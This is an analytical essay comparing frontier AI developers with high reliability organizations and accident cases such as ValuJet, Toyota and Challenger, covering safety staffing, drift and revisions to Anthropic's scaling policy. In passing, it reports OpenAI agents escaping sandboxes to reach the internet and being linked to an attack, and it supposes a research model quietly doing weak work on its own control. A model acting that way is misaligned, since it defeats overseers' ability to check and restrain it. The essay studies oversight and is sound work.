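A high reliability organization runs a hazardous operation for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers as examples. *Organizing for Reliability* explains that these groups attracted interest partly because theories of organizations assumed that people learn by trial and error, whereas in these groups "the first error was the last trial".

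In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority shifts in such organizations. In quiet periods, orders come down through the ranks. When the work speeds up, senior people defer to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a very junior sailor can halt landings on a carrier. A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. His superiors diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

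Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such findings into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They wrote that these organizations pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch what is actually happening, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise.

La Porte and Consolini also described the organizations' working conditions. The most important one for AI is that staff had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work. They also repeated much the same tasks every day, so they could rehearse them. The sailor knew that a missing tool was dangerous because everyone on a carrier knows what a clear deck looks like. Nobody knows as well what a clean transcript from a new AI agent should look like.

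Research on high reliability organizations has weaknesses even in its own field. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) argues that the research's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and that it confuses reliability with safety. Reliability means that a component does its job every time, while safety means that the system does not cause serious losses. An agent that never gives up on a task is very reliable, but its persistence may make it more dangerous.

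The researchers also chose organizations with good records and had no comparison group, so it is hard to know which habits produced those records. The Columbia board sensibly concluded that the theory did not entirely fit the accident but was extremely useful for describing the culture NASA ought to have.

### The debate about copying them

AI safety researchers have debated in online forums for several years whether AI companies should become high reliability organizations. Some argue that a company using each generation of models to help make the next one safe will need staff at every level who are ready to stop. One advocate thought that building such a culture had to be among a company's top three priorities, because a lower priority would lose out whenever it conflicted with a release.

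A sceptic replied that most lessons from aviation and medicine would not transfer. He argued that checklists work in those fields because people understand the work well enough to know what to put on them, and that people mostly don't understand AI research that well. He expected companies to import expensive procedures that did not fit, and to end up with symbolic gestures and normalized deviance.

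Suppose a developer requires a researcher to confirm thirty items before each experiment, most of which have nothing to do with her work. She finds that ticking them all without reading them saves twenty minutes and does no harm, and soon her colleagues do the same. When the company later adds an item that matters, such as whether the test environment can reach the internet, she ticks it without reading it.

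People can also become lax about rules that fit the hazard. Another participant, whose wife had worked with the Covid virus in a high-containment laboratory, said that highly trained staff there would put off replacing a filter or battery when their protective suits signalled that a replacement was due. This account is second-hand and concerns one laboratory, but it suggests that better rules would solve only part of the problem.

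Another suggestion was to copy companies that design computer chips or driverless cars. They build something new each time, as AI developers do, and a serious mistake can ruin them. They often have separate testing teams, sometimes larger than the design teams, to find as many important faults as possible. A driverless car company may start in one district in good weather and expand as the evidence improves. These companies are a closer comparison than an aircraft carrier, but chip testers have a specification to test against, and general-purpose models have nothing nearly as complete.

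Hospitals have made the best-known attempt to adopt high reliability practices in an industry that did not start with them. In one report, a programme of organizational changes reduced "serious safety events" to zero over nine years. This would be remarkable, but it depends heavily on the definition. An event counted only if staff had departed from the standard of care and the patient had suffered more than minor temporary harm. Somebody had to judge whether staff had departed from the standard, and if those judgments became more lenient as the target approached, the number would fall without any improvement in care. A hospital can also eliminate a few easily recognized kinds of error and still make many others.

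Even if the figures are right, they are not very encouraging for AI developers. Hospitals usually find out fairly soon when they have hurt a patient, and nearly everyone who works in one wants to avoid hurting patients. If changing a culture takes eight or nine years under those conditions, a developer that starts now would develop dozens of models before it finished.

### Culture and symbolic compliance

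Kroll and colleagues object to the idea that a company can install a safety culture. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture as if it were an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions people think are possible and legitimate, but does not by itself make those actions happen. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but whether the decision stands depends on the airline having already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a crash.

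Companies sometimes appoint an official critic to make up for a weak culture. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine. A critic also needs information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, the appointment is symbolic compliance, an activity associated with safety that does not reduce the risk.

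NASA told the board investigating the Columbia accident that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. After the foam strike, some engineers wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers spent at least as much time checking that people had followed the proper procedures as asking why anyone wanted the pictures.

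Feakins and colleagues use safety engineers' term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did. They report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Both views could be right, since a safety case that starts as a way of gathering evidence can become a formality once a release depends on it.

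The warning about culture applies less to operational control than to other safety work, because control depends partly on written rules about authority. A developer can decide in advance that a certain alarm ends a run and who may restart it, then set off the alarm on purpose to see whether the run stops. These rules will not create a culture in which people report bad news, but they are much easier to check than culture is. Research has no equivalent drill, and the number of safety papers a company publishes does not show how much it is learning.

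### OpenAI's shift towards control in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when some staff began using a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. The model failed in ways existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

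OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations and to improve the model's alignment over long tasks, which is at least partly research. It also began monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can look harmful together. It then let users see and control more of what the model was doing before restoring limited access.

OpenAI kept the early use small, treated unexpected behaviour as a reason to stop, and tried to understand it before going on. This is close to how the Columbia board wanted NASA to treat a developmental vehicle. By contrast, when the ExploitGym alert came on 27 June, the staff on call let the run continue. OpenAI evidently treated some of its work as experimental and some as routine in the same summer.

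OpenAI concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which Robinson later attacked. That conclusion rests on OpenAI's own account of the episode. It is fair for a small internal trial that the company can stop, but it would be much less persuasive if the first unexpected failure were irreversible.

The extra control for users deserves caution. Kroll and colleagues warn that people make poor backups for automated systems because they stop paying attention when they are not actively in charge. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars failed to recognize a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had failed too. An employee who has to supervise an agent for eight hours is in a similar position, and having a stop button may affect who is blamed for an accident more than it reduces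 the chance of one.

In September OpenAI published a post on safety cases for training runs. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier models concentrate on release, and they want developers to consider risks before and during training as well. For example, a developer might change the training data to keep a model from learning about biological weapons, or reject a design that would make the chain of thought harder to read.

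A safety case for a training run would have to cover both research and operational control. Researchers would have to explain what the model might become able to do and how anyone would notice if it did. Operators would need to know what the model may connect to, which measurements require a halt and who can order one. The model will change during the run, so the case would also have to state what would invalidate it partway through. If its writers start after the company has booked the computers and announced a date, they will be under pressure to conclude that the run is safe, as the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case concluded about the aircraft.

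Two posts are weak evidence that a company has changed. A developer has good reasons to write about control after an embarrassing loss of it, and the posts do not show how much money or senior attention the company has shifted to that work.

### What each loses when a company cuts or hurries it

When a company cuts control work, it loses protection immediately, but it may not have an accident for years. NASA headquarters had 120 civil servants working on the shuttle in 1993 and 12 in 2003, and the agency flew dozens of successful missions in between. Outsiders could have counted the missing people and inspections. The loss from closing a research team is harder to measure, because nobody can count the discoveries it would have made.

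When control work is hurried, usually only part of it gets done. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the submarine *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. The Navy had left safety-critical work out of its overhaul to get it back in service sooner. The Navy never established why the *Scorpion* sank, so the omitted work may not have been the cause. But the case shows how hurry can leave a system in service without a protection its owner had already decided it needed.

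Hurried research goes wrong less obviously, because researchers who need a result before the next release tend to choose questions they can answer by then, such as how often a model refuses a fixed list of requests. They tend to postpone the harder question of how the model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Adding staff may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite a classic finding from software engineering that adding programmers to a project often slows it down because more people have to coordinate.

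After a serious incident, a developer may well move its best safety researchers onto monitoring. That is probably right for the first few weeks, when they are the people most likely to understand the alarms. If they are still there a year later, the company will be monitoring new models for the kinds of misbehaviour its researchers already knew about when they moved.

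## Growth, safety headcount and what it measures

A company that moves its safety researchers onto monitoring can hire more researchers if it has the money. But the organizations in the best-known accident inquiries were mostly shrinking. The Ministry of Defence was cutting logistics costs in the years before the Nimrod fire, and NASA headquarters lost nine-tenths of its shuttle staff in the decade before the Columbia accident.

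Frontier developers are growing fast, and they are hiring safety staff along with other employees. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing.

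Money helps protect AI companies from the dangers of cuts, since a rich company can pay for the second inspector whom a poor one dismisses. But growth has caused accidents too, and two of the clearest cases involve an American airline and a Japanese carmaker.

### ValuJet Flight 592

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and eight flights a day. By December 1994 it had 22 aircraft and 124 flights a day, and by May 1996 it had 52 aircraft. The executive who took over operations and maintenance in June 1994 told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that he had found poor maintenance records and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", according to the NTSB's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* of August 1997. Early in 1995 he and the airline's president decided to add only 18 to 21 aircraft a year, but the fleet grew by about 26 that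 year.

ValuJet did routine checks itself but sent its aircraft elsewhere for heavy maintenance. It had contracts with 21 outside facilities, including SabreTech in Miami, where 587 people logged hours on three ValuJet aircraft in 1996. About 75 per cent of them were temporary workers employed by labour contractors. Only about a third of these temporary workers held a mechanic's licence, compared with two-thirds of SabreTech's own employees.

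Part of the job was to replace old oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. The instructions required a safety cap on every unspent generator, but SabreTech had no caps. Mechanics signed the work cards anyway. An inspector who knew about the missing caps also signed, because supervisors had assured him the shipping department would fix the problem. Someone left the boxes of generators in the shipping area without telling anyone there what they held. A clerk who wanted to clear the space assumed the canisters were empty and sent them to ValuJet, which had no authority to carry hazardous materials.

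On 11 May 1996, ValuJet's ramp workers loaded the boxes onto Flight 592 to Atlanta. Fire broke out soon after take-off, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

ValuJet had three representatives at SabreTech, two of whom were contractors. One noticed the uncapped generators and asked SabreTech to move them, but he did not follow up on the missing caps. The NTSB listed ValuJet's failure to oversee its maintenance contractors among the probable causes. It concluded that the airline had outgrown its ability to coordinate and supervise its maintenance.

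ValuJet had also outgrown its regulator. By late 1995 it was putting about 40 pilots a month through training. The FAA inspector in charge of its flight operations had one assistant, who spent almost all his time testing those pilots. The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors, and his superiors refused. Their staffing model indicated that the office needed no more inspectors and might have too many people in some areas. According to the manager, the model did not account for an airline's rapid growth.

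The number of inspections also looked reassuring, with FAA inspectors carrying out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet in about two and a half years, but none of the inspectors responsible for the airline's maintenance ever completed one at SabreTech. One of them started an inspection there in January 1996 but left after two or three hours to deal with a problem at another contractor.

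The FAA finally stopped the airline's expansion in February 1996, less than three months before the crash. This kept the fleet from further outgrowing its supervision, but the existing gap remained.

The crash had causes other than growth. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the NTSB directed its harshest criticism at the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire extinguishers in cargo holds of this kind. The board had recommended them in 1988 and thought Flight 592 would probably not have crashed with them. An early staff draft named the FAA and SabreTech as the probable causes and gave ValuJet's failings a smaller role. An airline that was not growing could have had the same unprotected cargo hold and used the same contractor. Growth better explains why so few people were in a position to notice the mistake.

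### Toyota's recalls

Toyota had a much longer record than ValuJet and was famous for quality. In 2009 and 2010 it recalled cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Kellman and Manning (2010), in *Toyota CEO apologizes for recall, accidents*, put the total at 8.5 million cars.

Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, told a congressional committee on 24 February 2010 that the company had traditionally put safety first, quality second and volume third, and that "these priorities became confused" (*Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda*, 2010). He said that Toyota had grown faster than it could develop its people and organization, and that employees had become less able to stop, think and make improvements.

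He also said that reports of problems had to go a long way to reach the division in Japan that decided whether to recall cars, and he thought that division had lacked the customer's point of view. He promised to give each region more say, to appoint a product safety executive and a panel of outside experts, and to have managers drive the cars themselves.

Toyota's president was apologizing with a company to protect, and growing too fast is one of the less damaging faults he could have admitted. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US criminal investigation. It also admitted misleading customers about safety problems behind the recalls, a deception that slower hiring would not have prevented.

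Still, Toyoda's account matches the ValuJet case in that both companies could add machines faster than they could add people who knew what to look for. Frontier developers can probably add AI agents even faster, because starting another thousand takes minutes if the computers are available.

### Four ways to count safety staff

A developer that announces it has more safety staff than ever is using absolute headcount, the simplest measure. Other measures are safety staff as a share of total staff, safety staff per unit of hazard, such as a release or an agent, and the number of experienced safety staff. Some of these four measures can rise while others fall, as an example with invented figures shows.

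| Invented developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 300 |
| Total staff | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff | 10% | 5% |
| Releases a year | 4 | 12 |
| Safety staff per release | 25 | 25 |
| AI agents in use | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Agents per member of safety staff | 10 | 100 |
| Experienced safety staff | 100 | 90 |

The last row assumes that all of the first 100 were experienced, and that 70 per cent of the later 300 are new. That gives 210 newcomers and 90 veterans, so at least ten of the original staff have left.

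The company has tripled its safety staff, but their share of the workforce has halved, and there are now ten times as many agents per safety employee. The most important measure depends on the kind of safety work. A research finding about how to detect deception is as useful for 30,000 agents as for 1,000, so absolute headcount is a reasonable guide to research capacity. Pre-release testing has to keep up with the number of releases, and monitoring has to keep up with the number of agents, although good software can do much of the monitoring.

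The share of staff who work on safety indicates little about workload but something about influence. If that share falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance that a random group of ten employees includes at least one person who works on safety falls from 65 to 40 per cent. Real meetings are not random, and a company can require a safety specialist at the important ones. But many small decisions about permissions or test environments are made outside those meetings.

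Staff per release is the one ratio that did not change, but the annual risk still increased because there were more releases. Suppose 25 people can hold the chance of a serious accident to 1 per cent per release. If releases are independent, the annual chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent, with four releases and 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4 per cent, with twelve. The developer is nearly three times as likely to have an accident that year, even though it is just as careful with each release. The risk would be higher still if more capable models need more than 25 people each.

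The fall in experienced staff is worse than it looks, because veterans have to train newcomers. If each of the 210 newcomers needs four hours a week of a veteran's time, training takes 840 of the 3,600 hours that 90 veterans work in a 40-hour week. That leaves the equivalent of about 69 veterans for everything else. The FAA's assistant inspector was in much the same position when he spent his days and nights testing new pilots. The burden is temporary if hiring slows down, but it continues for as long as the company doubles every year.

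New staff can be experienced, though. Robinson wants AI companies to hire the sort of person who has spent twenty years in nuclear safety. A newcomer may also notice a bad habit that everyone else has come to accept, as ValuJet's head of operations noticed the state of the maintenance records when he arrived. Rapid hiring could therefore slow the normalization of deviance in some teams, if the newcomers have enough standing that their colleagues listen to them.

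### What the public figures show

Frontier developers do not routinely publish how many people work on safety, how long they have been there, or how much computing power they get. The available figures tend to come from former employees, outside estimates or leaked memos, and their definitions differ.

Even Anthropic's total headcount is uncertain. Revelio Labs, a company that estimates workforces, puts it at 3,013 at the end of 2025, according to Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026). Observer's figure is about 700 lower. If Observer's figure is right, at least 57 per cent of the people at Anthropic on 30 September 2026 had joined since New Year; if Revelio's is right, at least 43 per cent had. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates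 median tenure at about nine months. This fits Observer's lower figure, but it is an outsider's estimate.

Sci-Tech Today also reports that Anthropic made 89 hires in policy, legal and safeguards work in 2026, and 1,948 hires of all kinds from January to July. If both figures cover the same months, policy, legal and safeguards hires were about 4.6 per cent of the total. The share hired for safety work could be higher or lower, because this category includes lawyers and policy staff as well as people who work on preventing misuse, and it may well leave out alignment researchers, who could be among the technical hires.

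Anthropic's newcomers are probably more experienced than those in the invented example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. In a year, juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of new technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of all technical staff, according to *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian summary of the same research on the-geek.ru. That helps in the short run, but a company that hires few juniors now will have fewer people in five years who learned its systems from the beginning.

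The best-known count of safety staff concerns OpenAI and is now more than two years old. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety remained. OpenAI uses "AGI" for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and the group studied how to keep such systems from causing a catastrophe. Those who left that year included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's "superalignment" team. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

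OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. On Kokotajlo's definition, AGI safety staff therefore fell from roughly 4 per cent of the company to about 1 per cent. The dates do not match exactly, and the safety count is one critic's estimate. It also excludes people who worked on the safety of existing models, and some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar research. The count is better evidence of lost experience than of a smaller safety effort overall, and it does not show how many people OpenAI employs on safety today.

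In August 2026, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose catastrophic risks, and moved senior members to other teams. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the company said it had research leaders for each type of risk, all reporting to its head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same people, so a safety headcount would be the same either way, even though one central team might notice a risk that falls between two specialists.

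Figures for computing power need as much care as figures for headcount. Safety researchers use computing power to train models and run experiments, so a large team with little of it may get less done than a small team with plenty. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to that date, spread over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the total would have shrunk each year as the company secured more, because the promise didn't cover later additions. If the total had since grown tenfold, the promised amount would have come to 2 per cent of it.

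OpenAI's management has described the other side of the ratio, the growing amount of work. In a July 2026 memo, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles were much shorter. As a result, he wrote, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo from a report in Wired. Chen was explaining a change in reporting lines, so he had a reason to emphasize coordination. But a company has little to gain from exaggerating how hard its safety work has become, so the memo is fairly strong evidence that the work has grown.

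Hiring can make coordination harder. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of 300 contains 44,850, about nine times as many. Most of those pairs never need to speak, but somebody has to work out which ones do. The website the-geek.ru reports that time spent in meetings at Anthropic rose by 20 per cent in a year.

In August 2026 Anthropic tried another way to add capacity, by reassigning about 150 engineers, just under 3 per cent of its September workforce, as part of an effort to improve alignment and security. Reassigned engineers already know the company's systems and whom to call, so they can be useful sooner than new recruits. However, they may know less about safety, and their old work has about 150 fewer people. The announcement gives only the starting number, so to know whether Anthropic's safety capacity had grown, we would also need to know how many of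 these engineers were still doing this work a year later.

### When agents do the safety research

All of these measures are based on the assumption that people do the safety work. In August 2026 Anthropic also published a study of AI systems that do safety research. If such systems become good enough, a developer with 50 safety researchers and thousands of agents could learn more than one with 500 researchers and no agents, and headcount would become a poor guide to research capacity.

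The limit would then be how much of the agents' work anyone can check. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, or all of it if the output doubled. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, an activity the researchers call "meta-work". Anthropic was studying itself and sells the agents, but the finding that people cannot keep up does little to promote them.

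At six agent hours to one human hour, agents do about 86 per cent of the combined hours. Similarly, temporary workers at SabreTech made up 75 per cent of the people who worked on ValuJet's aircraft. An agent's hour is not the same as a person's, and agents may be more careful than a tired mechanic. But in both cases the company depends on work that its own staff mostly did not do, and a signed card or a finished report does not show that the work was good.

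Some safety research is easy to check. If an agent claims to have found a way out of a sandbox, an engineer can try it. But if the agent reports that it searched and found none, the engineer can only judge how good the search was, which may take nearly as long as repeating it. Unfortunately, a decision to release a model depends heavily on reports that a search found nothing.

Suppose ten researchers have agents that produce 500 results a week, and each researcher can properly check five. Together they check 50, or one in ten. If 2 per cent of the results are seriously wrong, random checks will catch an average of one of the ten bad results each week. The researchers would do better to use their 50 checks on results that affect a safeguard or a release. Headcount still matters, because ten more people would double the number of checks, but only if they can tell a good result from a bad one.

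A developer could have a second model check the first. This would catch many ordinary errors cheaply, but it would be less reliable against mistakes that both models tend to make. If the research is about how to control the model doing it, there is also a conflict of interest with no close parallel at an airline. A model whose goals favored fewer restrictions could do honest work on most questions and weak work on how to control it, and a researcher who checked one result in ten might never notice.

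Outside assessors could do some of the checking. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, access to employees and publication. These assessors do not depend on OpenAI for promotion, and they can look at work that other outsiders would not see. But their time is also limited, and they could end up like the FAA inspector who reached SabreTech and was called away the same day.

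Before the ValuJet crash investigation finished, the NTSB asked the FAA to treat rapid growth as a reason in itself to supervise an airline more closely, along with the airline's complexity and accident history. A frontier developer could adopt a similar rule without waiting for a regulator. For example, each time its agents' working hours doubled, it could require an experienced person to review the agents' permissions and report how much of their safety-critical work anyone had checked. If nobody had time for the review, the developer would not increase the agents' hours until somebody did.

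## Telling drift from learning when the developer writes the standard

A developer that sets itself such a rule can change it. Suppose it later decides to hold a review only when its agents' hours have quadrupled. The new rule would read the same whether experience had shown that a review at every doubling wasted time or the reviews had simply got in the way of a release.

If the reviews were a nuisance and nothing had gone wrong yet, the change might be normalization of deviance. Diane Vaughan developed that idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where the original standard was unusually clear.

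### How a damaged seal became acceptable

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it. The design allowed no erosion of either ring, because hot gas was not supposed to reach them.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away a little over a millimetre of a primary O-ring. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, looked for a cause, tested damaged rings and found that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal. NASA accepted the risk and kept flying.

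Vaughan showed that for years engineers repeatedly found damage, investigated it and explained why it was tolerable, and the next safe flight seemed to prove them right. At first they accepted some erosion of the primary ring, then gas leaking past it, and by 1985 erosion of the secondary ring, which was the backup. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 14 of the 24 flights before the disaster showed erosion of primary rings, including nine of the last ten. NASA had put the joint in its most serious category, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle. That classification should have held up launches, but managers waived the restriction each time. One of them said afterwards that because NASA expected erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next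 flight".

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference against launching the next morning. The forecast was about −1 °C, and they had too little data on how the O-rings behaved below 12 °C. The coldest earlier launch had produced the worst leak, but there had also been a leak on a warm day, so the link with cold looked uncertain. Missing data would normally be a reason to wait, but NASA's managers wanted evidence that the cold was dangerous, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

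Engineers openly documented the erosion and managers signed the waivers, which is partly why Vaughan could reconstruct what happened. She could also compare the erosion with an earlier standard that allowed none. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, so engineers could measure how much rubber was missing.

Even a measurable record can be ambiguous. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study which found that the number of anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions fell in the years before Challenger and again before Columbia. The study's explanation was that NASA had got used to the anomalies and stopped reporting them, but the number would also have fallen if engineers had been fixing them. To tell the difference, somebody would have to check which of the anomalies missing from the reports were still occurring on the shuttle.

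Frontier developers have a few standards as clear as NASA's. One is that an agent in a sandbox should not reach the internet. Some of OpenAI's agents were reaching it by late May 2026, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Vaughan's account fits that episode fairly well, although the episode lasted weeks instead of years. Her account is harder to apply to a safety framework, because the thresholds are vague and the company can rewrite them.

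### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general picture of drift, in which an organization's daily work is a point moving inside three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers favour the cheaper ones and staff favour the easier ones, so the work tends to move towards the accident boundary even though nobody wants an accident.

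Managers can usually tell when they are running out of money, and staff know when they are overworked, but both may not find the accident boundary until they cross it. A safety campaign can move work away from the boundary for a while, but Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundary visible.

Departing from a procedure does not always bring an organization closer to an accident. *Rasmussen and practical drift* points out that written procedures for complex work are always incomplete, so staff must sometimes deviate from them. Judging whether a departure is dangerous requires at least a rough idea of where acceptable performance ends. Wiig et al., in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, suggest that hospitals ask patients and their families, because inquiries into English maternity services repeatedly found that hospitals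 had ignored warnings from families and staff.

Anthropic tried to mark the accident boundary in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds at which a model would need stricter safeguards. In a post explaining a new version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and the company has more powerful models by the time such a study finishes.

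An AI developer can locate its financial and workload boundaries about as well as any other company, but has only a vague idea of where the accident boundary is. That boundary can also move, which Rasmussen's picture needs to take into account. In most industries the work drifts while the boundary stays roughly fixed, but at a frontier developer the boundary can move towards the work, because safeguards that were adequate for one model may be too weak for the next. A company could therefore end up much closer to an accident after following exactly the same procedures for two years, and an auditor looking for departures from its rules would find none.

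### The organizations that drifted and had no accident

Vaughan started from a disaster and worked backwards, as most writers on drift have done. This method leaves out the organizations that had no disaster. Suppose that 1,000 organizations run similar hazardous plants, ten of them have a disaster, and investigators find drift at nine of the ten. Those nine accident reports can't show whether drift predicts disaster, because that depends on how many of the other 990 organizations also drifted, and nobody investigated them. If 891 of them had drifted, the disaster rate would be 1 per cent with or without drift, so drift would not be a warning sign. If only 291 had drifted, the rate would be 3 per cent for organizations that drifted and about 0.14 per cent for the rest, so drift would be an excellent warning sign.

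Investigators are also likely to find more drift when they know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who were told how a historical conflict ended gave that outcome a higher probability than people who were not told. An investigator who knows that a seal failed is likely to read old memos about seals as warnings, and has little reason to open the files on parts that worked.

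The review by Sedlar and colleagues, on which Barkett and colleagues rely, can't fill this gap. The researchers found 147 papers in four databases and included 33. They dropped 20 because they could not get the full text. By their count, 21 of the 33 used secondary data, and many were purely conceptual. One person did all the coding, and the researchers did not formally assess the papers' quality. They call their resulting model "preliminary and untested".

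Even the similarity between industries has limits. Eight of the nine papers on process industries, such as oil and chemicals, discussed people getting used to risk, but only three of the 14 healthcare papers did. The review also supports some of the four erosion mechanisms better than others, since its seven main themes include production pressure and the lack of bad consequences but not structural secrecy or weakening oversight.

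### A test that uses revisions

Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial way to tell drift from learning at AI companies without waiting for a disaster. They expect a company that is learning to revise its safety framework after new safety information, and to qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds. They expect a company that is normalizing deviance to revise its framework after competitive events, such as a rival's release, making the language more permissive and further entrenching clauses that let it adjust to its competitors. They leave the comparison to future work.

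Anthropic's policy suits the test well because the company has published at least nine versions with a log of the changes. The most important revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses once it no longer believes it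 has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but it has not yet matched them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In a close race between secretive companies, neither promise seems likely to cause much delay.

This clause is almost exactly what Barkett and colleagues expect normalization to produce. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but every developer can make it, including the least careful. Anthropic also says this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because of competition it expected, so a test that looks for a competitive event just before each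 revision could miss the connection.

The change to the thresholds is harder to classify. Version 3.0 calls for a "strong argument" that a risk is low, where earlier versions listed the safeguards required at each level. The change drew on real safety information, since the biology tests had proved inconclusive. But Anthropic was also getting close to a threshold. In a version history entry dated 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. To its credit, Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Under version 3.0, it expects to be able to make a strong argument that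 its models will not commit catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee that it can.

When a model is close to a threshold, the company has its best evidence about whether the threshold makes sense, but it also has its strongest reason to want a different one.

Anthropic also argues that a single company may be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards. It cites the research organization RAND, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". But RAND was describing its fifth level of security, and the recommendations in version 3.0 correspond roughly to the fourth. Evidence that a safeguard is hard to build also doesn't show that it is unnecessary. For example, if Thiokol's engineers had learned that a better joint would take two years to make, the old joint would have been no safer.

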